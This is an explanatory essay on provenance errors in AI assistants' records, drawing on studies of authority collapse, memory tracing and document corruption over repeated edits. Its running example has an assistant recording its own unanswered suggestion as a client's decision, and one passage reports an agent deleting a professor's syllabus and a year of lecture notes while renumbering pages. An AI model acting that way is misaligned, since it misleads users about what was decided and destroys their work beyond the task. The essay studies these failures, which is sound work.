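# How small provenance errors compound in records that AI assistants keep

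## Provenance, records and what an assistant does to them

The provenance of a recorded item is its source, author and date, and the steps that produced it. Bookkeepers, lawyers, doctors and project managers have long kept some of this information in invoice numbers, signatures, date stamps and footnotes, because it's hard to check or correct a record without knowing where it came from. Many of them now leave part of their record-keeping to an AI assistant, a system built on a language model that writes and updates records for a user. The assistant files receipts, takes notes and updates plans, and it sometimes makes provenance errors, which are entries whose stated or implied origin is wrong, whether or not their content is true.

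A consultant might have an assistant that keeps an expense ledger, notes on each client and a project plan. One afternoon the consultant complains that the week of 7 March, when a delivery is due, is too full. The assistant suggests moving the delivery to 14 March. The consultant doesn't respond to the suggestion and asks about a train receipt. That evening the assistant updates the plan and writes, under "Decisions", that the client has moved the delivery to 14 March. The client has never heard of this change. But the date matches the one in the conversation, the entry looks like the others around it, and next week the assistant will rely on it when booking a subcontractor.

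### A wrong value and a wrong origin

People who check records mostly look for wrong values, such as €840 where the receipt shows €480. A wrong origin is a separate fault, and either can occur without the other. If the client misremembers the budget as €50,000 and the assistant writes "€50,000, according to the client", the value is wrong but the provenance is correct. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, states that provenance shows whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the claim is true. Conversely, if the client would have been happy with 14 March but was never asked, the plan has the right date but still contains a provenance error, and the consultant has no email to produce when the client's finance team asks who approved the delay.

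Even when an entry's value is right, its origin matters, mostly because it determines what anyone may do with the entry. A consultant may rebook people on a client's decision but not on an assistant's suggestion. A price from a signed contract holds for the term of the contract, while the same price from a web page holds until somebody edits the page. When a source turns out to be wrong, people can follow its provenance links to the other entries that need fixing. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on AI agents with lasting memory, models a stored item as a value plus seven other fields, including the authority behind the item, the scope in which it applies, the chain of sources, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a commitment. According to the survey, most memory systems represent only the value explicitly.

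Value and origin are harder to separate in ordinary prose. "The client moved the delivery to 14 March" states both, so if the client didn't move it, the whole sentence could fairly be called false. But a checker is likely to check the date rather than the origin, and the date matches the conversation.

### Where-provenance and why-provenance

In database research, *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes where-provenance, the location a value was copied from, from why-provenance, the set of inputs that justify a result being in the output.

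*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference with a travel portal that has two tables. One lists the agencies BayTours (415-1200) and HarborCruz (831-3000) with their phone numbers. The other lists tours, including two BayTours boat trips (to Santa Cruz and to Monterey) and one HarborCruz boat trip. A query for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat trip returns both agencies.

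The where-provenance of "831-3000" is a single cell, the phone column of the HarborCruz row in the agency table. The why-provenance consists of witnesses. A set of input rows W is a witness for a result t of a query Q if those rows alone are enough to put t in the answer, that is, if t ∈ Q(W). HarborCruz has one minimal witness, its agency row together with its boat trip. BayTours has two, because its agency row needs only one of its two boat trips. BayTours therefore stays in the answer if it cancels its Monterey trip but drops out if it cancels both, even though the cell that holds its phone number hasn't changed.

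In the database literature, the lineage of a result is the set of all input rows that contributed to it. For BayTours, the lineage is all three rows, and it does not show that either trip would have been enough. In records that an assistant keeps, an entry's lineage is the chain of earlier records it was derived from. For example, a chat leads to a line in the plan, which leads to a subcontractor's booking, which leads to an invoice. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats an assistant's memory the same way, as source facts and the conclusions derived from them.

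Cheney and colleagues give two queries that always return identical answers, but one takes the agency's name from the agency table and the other takes it from the tour table. The word "HarborCruz" therefore has a different where-provenance in each, so nobody can tell from the text alone where it came from. With a database, it's at least possible to inspect the query and run it again. An assistant's edit leaves no query behind unless somebody designed the system to log its steps.

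Where-provenance also requires an exact copy. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) notes that methods for databases that people maintain by hand connect an item only to exact copies elsewhere and don't follow it through other operations. Most of what an assistant writes in a notes file is paraphrase. "€480" in the ledger can point to a cell or a line on a receipt, but "client seems nervous about the launch" can only point to a stretch of conversation that may or may not justify it. The 14 March entry is the reverse case. The where-provenance of its date is a chat message, but "the client decided" has no witness because there is no message from the client.

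These problems predate language models. In *Data Provenance* (2001), the slides of a talk, Buneman and colleagues observed that copying, transcribing and transforming databases typically loses provenance, and that much of the work on scientific databases was manual. An assistant does the same kind of work faster, and no one remembers having done it.

### What an assistant does to a record

It helps to split that work into five operations and ask of each whether it can change an origin while leaving the words alone.

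| Operation | What the consultant's assistant does | Can the origin change while the words stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Copies a line from a chat, email or receipt into a record | Yes. The exact sentence can land under the wrong client, speaker or date |
| Condense | Shortens a long conversation to a few lasting notes | Yes. "Move the delivery to 14 March" survives and "I suggest" doesn't |
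| Rewrite | Rewords, merges or rearranges existing entries | Yes, when a line moves from "Proposals" to "Decisions" |
| Derive | Computes a total, a deadline or a conclusion from earlier entries | Not for the inputs. The result is new text, though it can pass for a source figure |
| Retrieve | Finds an old entry and uses it in new work | Not by reading alone. Yes, once the assistant saves what it read as a new entry |

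Condensing has the worst reputation for losing provenance. Ding and colleagues call provenance "usually the first casualty of consolidation", because a summary merges many sourced entries into one with no source. When a summary keeps a claim but drops the conditions on its use, the result is called authority collapse. Rewriting deserves as much suspicion, because a word-by-word comparison of two versions of a plan may make a line that moved under a new heading look like harmless tidying.

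Retrieval is often less safe than it looks. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes how repeated retrieval, summarising and writing back can leave several retrievable traces of a single source. After three weeks, the consultant's plan, client notes and status report may all give 14 March. Someone who compares them will find that they agree, even though all three dates come from one suggestion that nobody answered.

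Research has focused more on retrieving and writing entries than on checking them. Of the works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieval, 200 with writing, and 87 with any check between writing an entry and trusting it. Another survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), finds that memory systems often give limited support for tracing where an item came from, and argues that a user's statement, a tool's output and an agent's own reflection should carry different degrees of trust. Both surveys cover the research literature, so commercial bookkeeping or case-management products may do better.

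### Five kinds of provenance error

- Wrong source: the ledger cites the hotel's invoice for a charge of €212, but the figure came from the booking confirmation.
- Wrong speaker: the client notes credit the client's finance director with a worry about costs that the consultant had voiced.
- Wrong status: the plan lists a suggestion as a decision, or an estimate as an actual cost.
- Wrong date or version: the plan takes its scope of work from the January proposal, though the client signed a February revision.
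- Wrong person or account: a taxi ride for one client goes on another client's account, with the right amount and the right day.

These kinds of error can overlap. The 14 March entry has both the wrong speaker (the client instead of the assistant) and the wrong status. Some kinds also tend to introduce a wrong value, as using an old version of a proposal usually does, and these are easier to catch.

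An error of this sort can also arise when the stored entry is accurate but the agent applies it to a different person or time. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how remembered information misleads agents, includes a case in which a user's tolerance for uncertainty should not carry over to a group that has to live with the decision. In another case, an agent recognises a user's new interest in Indian classical music theory but still ties its answer to an old interest in Pacific Island texts.

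Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the consultant's case fairly directly in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. They built 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining cold sales pitches, and the user either accepts it or moves on without responding to it. They placed these exchanges in histories of 18 sessions spread over several months, then ran two personal agents with their own memory systems, Hermes and OpenJarvis, on the models Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-Flash. Of the ignored proposals that the agents kept in memory, 86% to 100% were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user. With memory switched on, the agents also carried out ignored proposals 4 to 14 percentage points more often.

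Those rates are startling, but they need some discounting because the conversations were synthetic, the percentages leave out proposals that the agents never stored, and both models are small, well short of the strongest available in late 2026. A better model might do much better, but there is a hint in the same study that reasoning ability isn't the main bottleneck. Chen and colleagues scored how often an agent both acted on an accepted proposal and asked before acting on the matching ignored one. When DeepSeek-Flash had the raw conversation, letting it reason before it acted raised that score from 0.06 to 0.16. When its input stated whether the user had accepted each proposal, the score with reasoning was 0.73.

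In real use, people ignore an assistant's suggestions often enough to create many opportunities for provenance errors. In WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users did not take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly.

### Why heavy users are more exposed

The simplest reason is volume. If each entry has a chance p of a wrong origin, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among n entries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were one in 200, for example, a user with 100 entries would have a 39% chance of at least one error, and a user with 1,000 would almost certainly have one and should expect about five. Real errors probably cluster, since an assistant that misfiles one client's taxi fare is likely to misfile the next one too. For the same p, clustering leaves the average for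 1,000 entries at five but makes a record with no errors somewhat more likely than the formula gives, and a user who has one error will tend to have several.

Heavy users also reuse more of what their assistants produce. An occasional user reads a summary and discards it, so an error in it doesn't spread. A heavy user's assistant starts each task from what it stored during earlier ones, and every plan, invoice or status report that draws on a wrong entry becomes another record derived from the error.

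Frequent users of AI at work probably also reread old entries less, though this is more inference than measurement. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which these users say they now spend less time searching and writing. While searching and writing, people used to come across old entries by accident and notice that one was wrong.

The best figures on how much record-keeping professionals have handed over to AI come from Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), a survey of 1,514 professionals in 27 countries in October and November 2025. Among those in tax and accounting who use generative AI, 53% use it for accounting or bookkeeping. Among users in corporate risk and fraud, 66% use it for knowledge management. About 82% of all users use it at least weekly. Only 15% of respondents said their organisation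 used agentic AI, which completes multi-step tasks without step-by-step guidance. Thomson Reuters sells software to these professions and screened respondents for familiarity with AI, so the true shares may be lower, though they may also have risen in the year since.

The American Medical Association's (AMA) *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports that 30% of physicians in its 2026 survey use AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. The trade publication Becker's, in *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years*, adds that 28% use it to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. The survey's headline figure of 81% is less reliable. Becker's describes it as the share of physicians who reported "awareness or use" of AI, while the AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, describes it as the share who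 use AI. Assistants make the same kind of error when they change the status of a claim.

In May 2026, 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for their jobs, up from 40.7% six months earlier, but it accounted for just 6.3% of work hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). About four in ten of those who use AI at work use it to consolidate information or data, according to a 2025 Gallup survey cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These figures don't show much about what share of a ledger or case file an assistant wrote. An accountant who asks a chatbot how to book a lease and one whose assistant posts every entry both count as using AI for bookkeeping, but only the second faces much risk from a wrong origin in the ledger.

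## How an assistant loses track of who said what

The consultant's assistant wrote that the client had moved the delivery to 14 March, but the assistant had suggested that date itself a few hours earlier. Its language model may have reread the conversation and attributed its own suggestion to the client. Or it may have condensed the conversation into a note, such as "Delivery moves to 14 March", and filled in the missing speaker when it updated the plan. More careful reading would prevent only the first error, because the note left out who suggested the date.

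### Mistaking its own words for the user's

Before each reply, a language model receives the conversation so far as one long text, with markers showing where each turn begins and whose it is. It doesn't remember writing a sentence the way a person might. The afternoon's suggestion comes back as a few words in that text, close to the consultant's complaint about a full week. To credit the suggestion correctly, the model has to find the passage, match it to the right marker and name that speaker in the sentence it is writing, and it can fail at any of these steps.

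Psychologists call the ability to tell what one heard from what one imagined "reality monitoring", and people are far from perfect at it. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a word-pair test of this ability for language models. In half of the trials, the model received both words of a pair and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to produce the second. It then had to state whether each second word had been given to it or was its own, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. The six models were all open: Llama 3.3, Llama 4, and two sizes of Gemma 3, each size with and without extra training for running at lower numerical precision.

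When the question about a word's source came right after the word, every model correctly identified 100% of its own words. Scores on supplied words ranged from 48% for the smallest model in one version of the test to 100% for Llama 3.3. Much of that variation came from copying errors. When a model wrote down a different word from the one it received, it tended to label the word it wrote as its own, which is arguably not a wrong answer.

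A delay reversed the pattern in a second experiment, in which each model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before answering any questions about where the words came from. The models correctly classified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of the words they had generated.

The models scored 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, mostly because they tended to credit words to the user, not because they knew the answer and gave the opposite. Together, the two scores imply that the models answered "external" about 69% of the time. A model that gave that answer at random, at that rate, would score 69% on supplied words and 31% on its own, about seven points below each of the real scores. That difference reflects a slight ability to tell the two apart.

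In signal detection theory, d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well a model distinguishes its own words from the user's, separately from any bias toward one source. H is the share of its own words that the model calls its own, F is the share of the user's words that it wrongly calls its own, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If a model can't tell the sources apart, H equals F and d′ is zero, however strongly it favors one source. Ranjan and colleagues found values near zero for most of the models. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with about 2.0 after the shorter sequence and 1.6 after the longer one. One version of Gemma 3 called all its own words external in 376 of 400 runs.

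Telling the models after each answer whether they had been right removed the bias but hardly changed their average accuracy. They scored 56.5% on supplied words and 56.7% on their own. Individual models reacted very differently, and the smallest Gemma began to give systematically reversed answers. Asking a model how sure it was wouldn't have helped either, because after the delay, average confidence on right and wrong answers differed by about a thousandth of a point on the six-point scale.

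The direction of this bias is worrying in the consultant's case, because the model would tend to credit its own proposal of 14 March to the person it was talking to. It could then easily credit the client, since clients usually decide delivery dates and the consultant speaks for this one.

It is unclear how far the result applies to current assistants. The six models Ranjan and colleagues tested were not frontier models, and they are old by the standards of late 2026. Single words also carry fewer clues about their origin than a sentence about a delivery does. The researchers left the context length at the software's default, so if a long run exceeded that limit, the early turns would have dropped out and the model could only have guessed. I expect a strong model with the whole conversation in its context to do much better, and some evidence below supports this.

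### Keeping the claim and dropping the source

Few assistants reread everything they have been told. Many use consolidation, in which a model reads a finished stretch of conversation and writes a list of short memories for use in later tasks. Each memory should make sense on its own, and "The user's home city is Asterhaven" does so as well as the longer "A third-party report says that the user's home city is Asterhaven". An assistant working from the shorter version can't tell that the user never mentioned the city.

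The Asterhaven example comes from AuthMem-Bench, a test for authority collapse presented in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built the test from 50 customer-service conversations with airlines, shops and telecoms companies. They inserted a claim into each conversation in two ways. In one version, the user states the claim directly. In the other, it comes from a source that can't speak for the user, such as a third-party report or a suggestion by the assistant that the user never takes up. The two versions are otherwise identical, including the task that will later call for the claim. Seven such changes of source in each of the 50 conversations give 350 pairs.

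To decide what counts as a collapse, they needed a policy on who may authorise what. Theirs has three labels:

- Authorised: anything the user says. It can support facts about the user, preferences, decisions and standing instructions.
- Attested: anything the assistant says. It can go on file as the assistant's statement, but it doesn't establish what the user wants.
- Unendorsed: anything a tool returns, including documents and search results. The assistant can keep it as context but needs the user's approval before a protected action relies on it.

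A stored memory has gained false authority whenever its wording implies a use that the claim's label doesn't permit. For example, "The user's home city is Asterhaven" implies that an assistant may update the user's profile, but a label of "third-party report" doesn't permit that. As with any provenance error, the claim itself may still be true.

This policy is too crude for the consultant's work. An email in which the client approves 14 March would get the lowest label because it reaches the assistant through an email tool, although it's the best possible authority. A careless remark by the consultant about what the client wants would get the highest label. The email shows why Ding and colleagues list authority separately from the chain of sources. The assistant can record the email's provenance perfectly, and a rule based on the channel can still give it the wrong authority. Zhan and colleagues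 allow for other policies, with separate labels for trusted tools, but somebody has to write them for each line of work.

The tests paired each of seven models with seven sets of memory-writing instructions. Five sets came from the memory products Mem0 (two versions), LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, and the other two were a Mem0-like baseline and a minimal control. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. In the remaining one, the model stored none of the 350 unauthorised claims, so authority collapse could not occur.

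On average, the models kept 26.0% of the unauthorised claims and upgraded 17.8% by writing them down without their limits. About two thirds of the claims that survived therefore lost their limits on the way. The models differed a lot, and mostly in how much they kept:

| Model | Unauthorised claims kept | Claims upgraded | Upgraded share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 5.2% | 47% |
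| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.7% | 6.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.6% | 16.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.8% | 20.2% | 85% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 34.4% | 25.5% | 74% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8% | 20.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 30.4% | 77% |

GPT-5.5 looks about six times safer than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the third column but less than twice as safe in the fourth. Forgetting is a poor safeguard for record-keeping, especially since the models also dropped 38.5% of the claims that users had stated directly.

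The 14 March entry shows one of the seven changes of source, in which an assistant's suggestion is recorded as a user's decision. The models kept 27.4% of these suggestions and stored 13.0% as decisions, which is 47% of those they kept. That is well below the 86% to 100% that Chen and colleagues measured for ignored proposals in working agents. The gap may exist because they tested smaller models, or because they tested full agents rather than a single memory-writing prompt. The models made more errors with third-party reports than with suggestions, storing 72% of the reports they kept as plain facts about the user.

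### How much better instructions help

Zhan and colleagues then tested whether the models could keep the source when asked. They tagged the inserted claim and told the models to store it. The models kept 83.5% of the unauthorised claims and upgraded 55.8%, compared with 25.3% and 21.6% under the same instructions without the tag. Much of the problem had therefore gone unseen because the models forgot most of the claims. When the instructions also required the models to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim, the models kept about as many claims but upgraded only 9.9%.

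Gemini 3.1 Pro, the worst model in the main test, fell to 0.6%, but GPT-5.4 mini still upgraded 29.7%. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main vulnerability lies in the underlying model, which I think understates their result. In the main test, models upgraded 96% of the unauthorised claims they kept under the Mem0-like instructions, which told them not to add provenance metadata, and 47% under LangMem's, which asked for caveats on reported or uncertain information. The model largely determines how much gets stored, while the instructions have more influence on whether a stored claim keeps its source.

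Zhan and colleagues tested the better instructions only together with the tag. Real conversations don't have a tag on the one sentence that needs care, so the instructions may not work as well for anyone who copies them. The percentages come from an AI judge, although a check with two other models changed fewer than 1% of its verdicts. The researchers ran each case once, and they tested the memory products' instructions in a shared setup rather than in the products themselves. The seven models were current in mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

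### From a bare claim to an action

A lost source causes harm when the assistant acts. To measure this separately, Zhan and colleagues skipped the writing step and gave each model a ready-made memory, then a task, such as changing a setting in the user's profile, that required a detail from that memory. Each figure below is an average over the seven models.

| What the model received | Unauthorised claims acted on | Authorised claims acted on | Assistant's suggestions acted on |
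|---|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% | 68.0% |
| The bare claim and a general warning about unreliable memories | 26.2% | 26.1% | 40.6% |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% | 62.6% |
| The bare claim with an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% | 17.7% |
| The claim with its source in words and a label | 2.7% | 53.9% | 11.7% |

With the bare claim, the models acted at almost the same rate whether or not the user had authorised the action, as expected if nothing in the text distinguishes the two cases. Even authorised actions succeeded only about half the time, partly because the scoring accepted only the exact tool call. A general warning halved both rates, so the models acted less often but were no better at telling the cases apart.

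The third row shows that the models acted on openly attributed suggestions 62.6% of the time. Even if the consultant's assistant had written "The assistant suggested moving the delivery to 14 March", a later task might well have treated the date as settled. The settings in this part of the test were low-risk, and a model might hesitate more before rebooking a subcontractor. Still, clear attribution seems to be weak protection when a task is missing a value and the attributed suggestion supplies one.

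Labels worked far better. Most of the remaining errors came from GPT-5.4 mini. The other six models acted on at most 1.7% of unauthorised claims when they had both a label and the source in words. But the labels came with a short explanation of what each one allowed, and the attributed sentences didn't. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the explanation, and attributed sentences might have done much better than 40.5% with the same explanation.

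These labels were correct because the researchers supplied them. In ordinary use, something has to produce them, so Zhan and colleagues built a complete pipeline:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the conversation and writes the memories.
2. Qwen3.7-Max reads the same conversation, with numbered messages, and picks the one message that best establishes each memory.
3. A few lines of code turn the role of that message's sender into a label and store it with the memory.
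4. Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the later task, the memories and the labels, and acts.

With labels, the pipeline's unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases (16.9%) to none, while authorised actions went from 139 to 140. On the 70 cases held back during model selection, unauthorised actions fell from 10 to none. A true rate of several per cent could still produce zero in a sample of this size; Zhan and colleagues put the upper limit at 7.1% for the full set. The pipeline also completed only 40% of the tasks that users had authorised, in part because labels can't restore claims that the model never recorded.

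The second step also tests whether newer models can tell who said what when they have the full conversation. They seem fairly good at it. Across the seven models, the chosen message had the right kind of sender for 89% to 96% of memories. This suggests that authority collapse in these models happens mostly because they fail to write the source down, and less often because they are confused about what the source was.

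I would be careful about applying that to the 14 March case. In the final pipeline, the labels agreed with a reference in 98.7% of 4,453 memories, but most of those memories came from the user, and only 19 came from the assistant's own words. Qwen3.7-Max labelled 13 of the 19 correctly and credited 4 to the user, the same mistake that the consultant's assistant made. Nineteen memories are too few for a reliable rate.

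### Writing, updating, retrieving and answering

A memory can also start out correct and lose its source or date later. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) recorded every operation of four memory systems as a graph, linking each message to the memories and answers that depended on it. Annotators then traced 160 wrong answers, 40 from each system, back to the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have fixed the answer. The faults included extraction errors, where the information never reached the memory; update errors, where a later edit removed or damaged it; retrieval errors, where the system stored it but failed to find it; and response errors, where the model had it but still answered wrongly.

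Where failures began depended on how each system worked. They more often began at extraction or update in Mem0, which extracts short facts and keeps revising them, and in a simple system that kept as much of the conversation as fitted into a fixed window. Retrieval and response errors were more prominent in a system that searched stored chunks of the original conversation, and in EverMemOS, which has a more robust extraction step. All four systems made response errors. The annotators found no deletion errors, probably because only Mem0 deletes memories and it rarely does.

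An update can introduce an error into a record that was correct. Mem0 had stored a user's remark about an artwork made "last week" with the right date in August, but an update changed the date to October and left the content alone. It had also stored that a new tennis racket came from a sports shop in town, but an update replaced this with a note about improving the user's game with a new racket and left out the shop. In a third case, Mem0 overwrote a visit to one car show with a later visit to another. These examples come from a report that GPT-5.4 wrote from automatic diagnoses, and Deng and colleagues warn that it may contain minor errors.

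The same report describes a drawback of storing only what the user says, an obvious defence against the 14 March error. Mem0's extraction step followed this rule, so the system didn't store an assistant's list of music venues and couldn't recall it when the user later asked. The consultant would have the same trouble, because many of the assistant's suggestions are worth keeping, as long as they stay recorded as suggestions.

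All four systems ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so the mix of errors could be quite different now. MemTrace also starts from wrong answers, so it would miss a provenance error that leaves the answer right.

Tracing faults is hard even with a complete log. The graphs averaged more than 2,000 nodes, and pairs of annotators disagreed on between 3% and 46% of the cases they both annotated. The better of two automatic methods, running on GPT-5.4, identified the exact faulty operation 46% of the time. Even imperfect tracing helped with repairs. When Deng and colleagues used it to decide which of Mem0's instructions to rewrite, the system's score on a memory test rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. The score fell to 44.7% when they rewrote all the instructions without tracing the faults.

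### Meetings with several speakers

In all of these experiments, the text arrived with the right speaker on every turn. For meeting notes, software first has to turn the recording into text, split it by voice and attach a name to each voice, and it can make mistakes when people interrupt each other or share a microphone. Suppose the consultant says on a call, "We could live with the 14th", and the software credits the remark to the client's finance director. A model that follows every instruction about preserving sources will then write that the finance director accepted 14 March. Checking the note against the transcript won't reveal the error, because the two will match. Correcting it requires the recording or someone who was on the call.

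The labelling remedy is also not easy to apply to calls. Zhan and colleagues' policy distinguishes a user, an assistant and tools, but a call may include four people with different authority to make decisions. If the transcript reaches the assistant as a document, the policy labels every remark in it unendorsed, from the finance director's approval to a joke about the deadline. That is safe, but the consultant must then confirm each decision by hand. A finer policy would require information about who each speaker is and what they may approve, and its labels could be no more reliable than the names in the transcript. None of these studies used recorded speech, so their error rates don't include mistakes in identifying speakers.

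## How repeated editing damages a document

Once the 14 March entry is in the consultant's plan, the assistant keeps editing the file around it, adding tasks, merging in a subcontractor's schedule and splitting off a version for the client. Each edit can damage something that was correct.

The simplest model of this damage reuses the independent-error formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with n as the number of edits to one file instead of the number of entries. If each edit has a 1% chance (p) of introducing an error, the chance of at least one error is 18% after 20 edits and 63% after 100.

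Critics of language models have applied the same arithmetic to single answers. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) restates their argument that a model that gets 1% of tokens (words or pieces of words) wrong will write a 100-token passage without error only 37% of the time, and a long text almost never. The paper counters that most of the risk comes from a few difficult tokens. If a text of n tokens has k difficult ones with error rate a, and the others have a much lower rate b, the chance of a correct text is about (1 − a)ᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which falls slowly with length as long as k grows slowly. Edits might follow the same pattern, with a few hard ones causing most of the damage.

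### Making an edit and undoing it

Scoring an edited file normally requires an expert to write a correct version for comparison. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this by using edits that can be exactly reversed. In one case, a model splits the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so any difference in content is damage.

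The split and the merge together make one round trip, which counts as two interactions. The main test runs ten round trips in a row, each starting from the previous one's output.

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 kinds of professional document, including ledgers, recipes, crystallography files and sheet music. It has 310 sets of real documents, each 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, with 5 to 10 reversible edits per set. The model also receives distractor files that are on the same topic but irrelevant to the edit.

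For each kind of document, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a file into its parts and compares them with the original. Ingredients make up 40% of a recipe's score, steps 40% and tips 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. General-purpose measures did much worse. On files of roughly the right length, GPT 5.4's own ratings of how well the content had survived explained less than a quarter of the variation in these scores. This suggests that one model may not be able to check another's edits reliably just by reading them.

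A model could score well by leaving the file unedited, because there would be nothing to undo. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 review 12,409 steps, and it classified 93.8% of them as full or partial attempts at the edit. However, about one step in six was only a partial attempt, and a partial edit is easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### Scores over ten round trips

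Across the 19 models, the average score fell by about half over 20 interactions. The three best models lost about a quarter. The last column below shows the final score each would have had if every round trip had preserved the same proportion of the content as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
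| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |

If GPT 5.4 had kept losing 5.7% of its score in each round trip, as it did in the first, it would have finished the tenth with about 56 points (0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56). It finished 16 points higher because its losses shrank, reaching 0.6 points in the tenth round trip. Laban and colleagues also ran a test of 50 round trips, in which a constant rate would have left the model with about 5 points. It finished with 58.7, and its score was still falling.

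A short trial predicts these outcomes poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, at 91.5 and 91.1, but ended at 48.3 and 64.1.

### A few large losses

Most individual runs lose content in large drops, although averages like these suggest that a little is lost at each edit. Laban and colleagues call a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points a critical failure, and they attribute about 80% of all damage to such failures. Their figures for individual models range from 81% for GPT 5.4 to 97% for the weakest model.

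With GPT 5.4, 45% of runs had no critical failure. The other runs lost about 48 points to critical failures on average, while smaller losses came to about 6 points per run. Few documents therefore probably scored near the average of 71.5. After 20 edits, a consultant might get back a plan with a few small errors, or one with half its content missing or wrong.

Casual checking is therefore less informative than it seems. Someone who reads the first few edits closely will usually find them fine and may stop reading, but catching rare errors by sampling takes many more checks. Some large losses are easy to notice. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that a Claude agent had deleted the syllabus and a year of the professor's lecture notes.

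Critical failures also allow a fairer test of the independent-error formula, because that formula gives the chance that an error has happened, not how much content is left.

| Model | Runs with a critical failure in the first round trip | Formula's prediction for ten round trips | Observed after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 49% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7% | 77% | 49.7% |
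| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 78% | 55.2% |

The formula overestimates all three.

### Why the damage slows

No experiment has settled this, so the explanations here are inferences from the published figures.

Repetition is probably one reason the loss per round trip shrinks. Most document sets have fewer than ten edits, so later round trips reuse earlier edits. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single edit ten times. The first round trip lost about as many points as usual, but the final score was 87.1, compared with 66.9 for varied edits. Perhaps the model reaches a version of the file that it can convert back and forth without further damage. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because in the main test GPT 5.4's loss per round trip had already dropped from 5.7 points to 2.6 by the fifth, when most of the edits were still new.

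Documents also differ in how fragile they are. Suppose that half of them have a 25% chance of a critical failure in each round trip and the other half have a 3% chance. The average in the first round trip is 14%, close to GPT 5.4's figure, and the formula would predict failures in 78% of runs after ten. The true share would be 60%, even though each document's risk stays the same, because nearly all the fragile documents fail early and most of the sturdy ones survive. The real benchmark has differences of this kind, since 17 of the 19 models handled Python code without significant loss while most other kinds of document suffered badly.

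Researchers have similarly debated how AI agents fail on long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's failure rate is roughly constant over a task, so its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Later analyses used a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^κ], where S is the chance of getting through a task of length t without failing and s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls over the course of the task if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites κ estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for state-of-the-art models, but shows that differences between tasks can produce a κ below 1 even if the failure rate within each task is constant.

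The critical failures in DELEGATE-52 give similar values of κ. With t counted in round trips, κ = log₁₀[ln S(10) / ln S(1)], which is about 0.67 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.73 for GPT 5.4 and 0.85 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are rough estimates from two points on each curve, and the other analyses measure t in minutes of human work rather than round trips.

The same selection may happen inside a document. If each edit damaged a constant share of the remaining content, the amount lost would already shrink with each edit. The slowing goes beyond this, which requires the surviving content to be sturdier than average. In the consultant's files, a loosely worded note about the client's mood might disappear in the first few edits, while a column of dates might survive them all.

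If losses slowed mainly because the benchmark repeated the same kinds of edit, they will slow less for a consultant who keeps asking for new kinds. Laban and colleagues expect that ten different edits per document would have produced larger losses.

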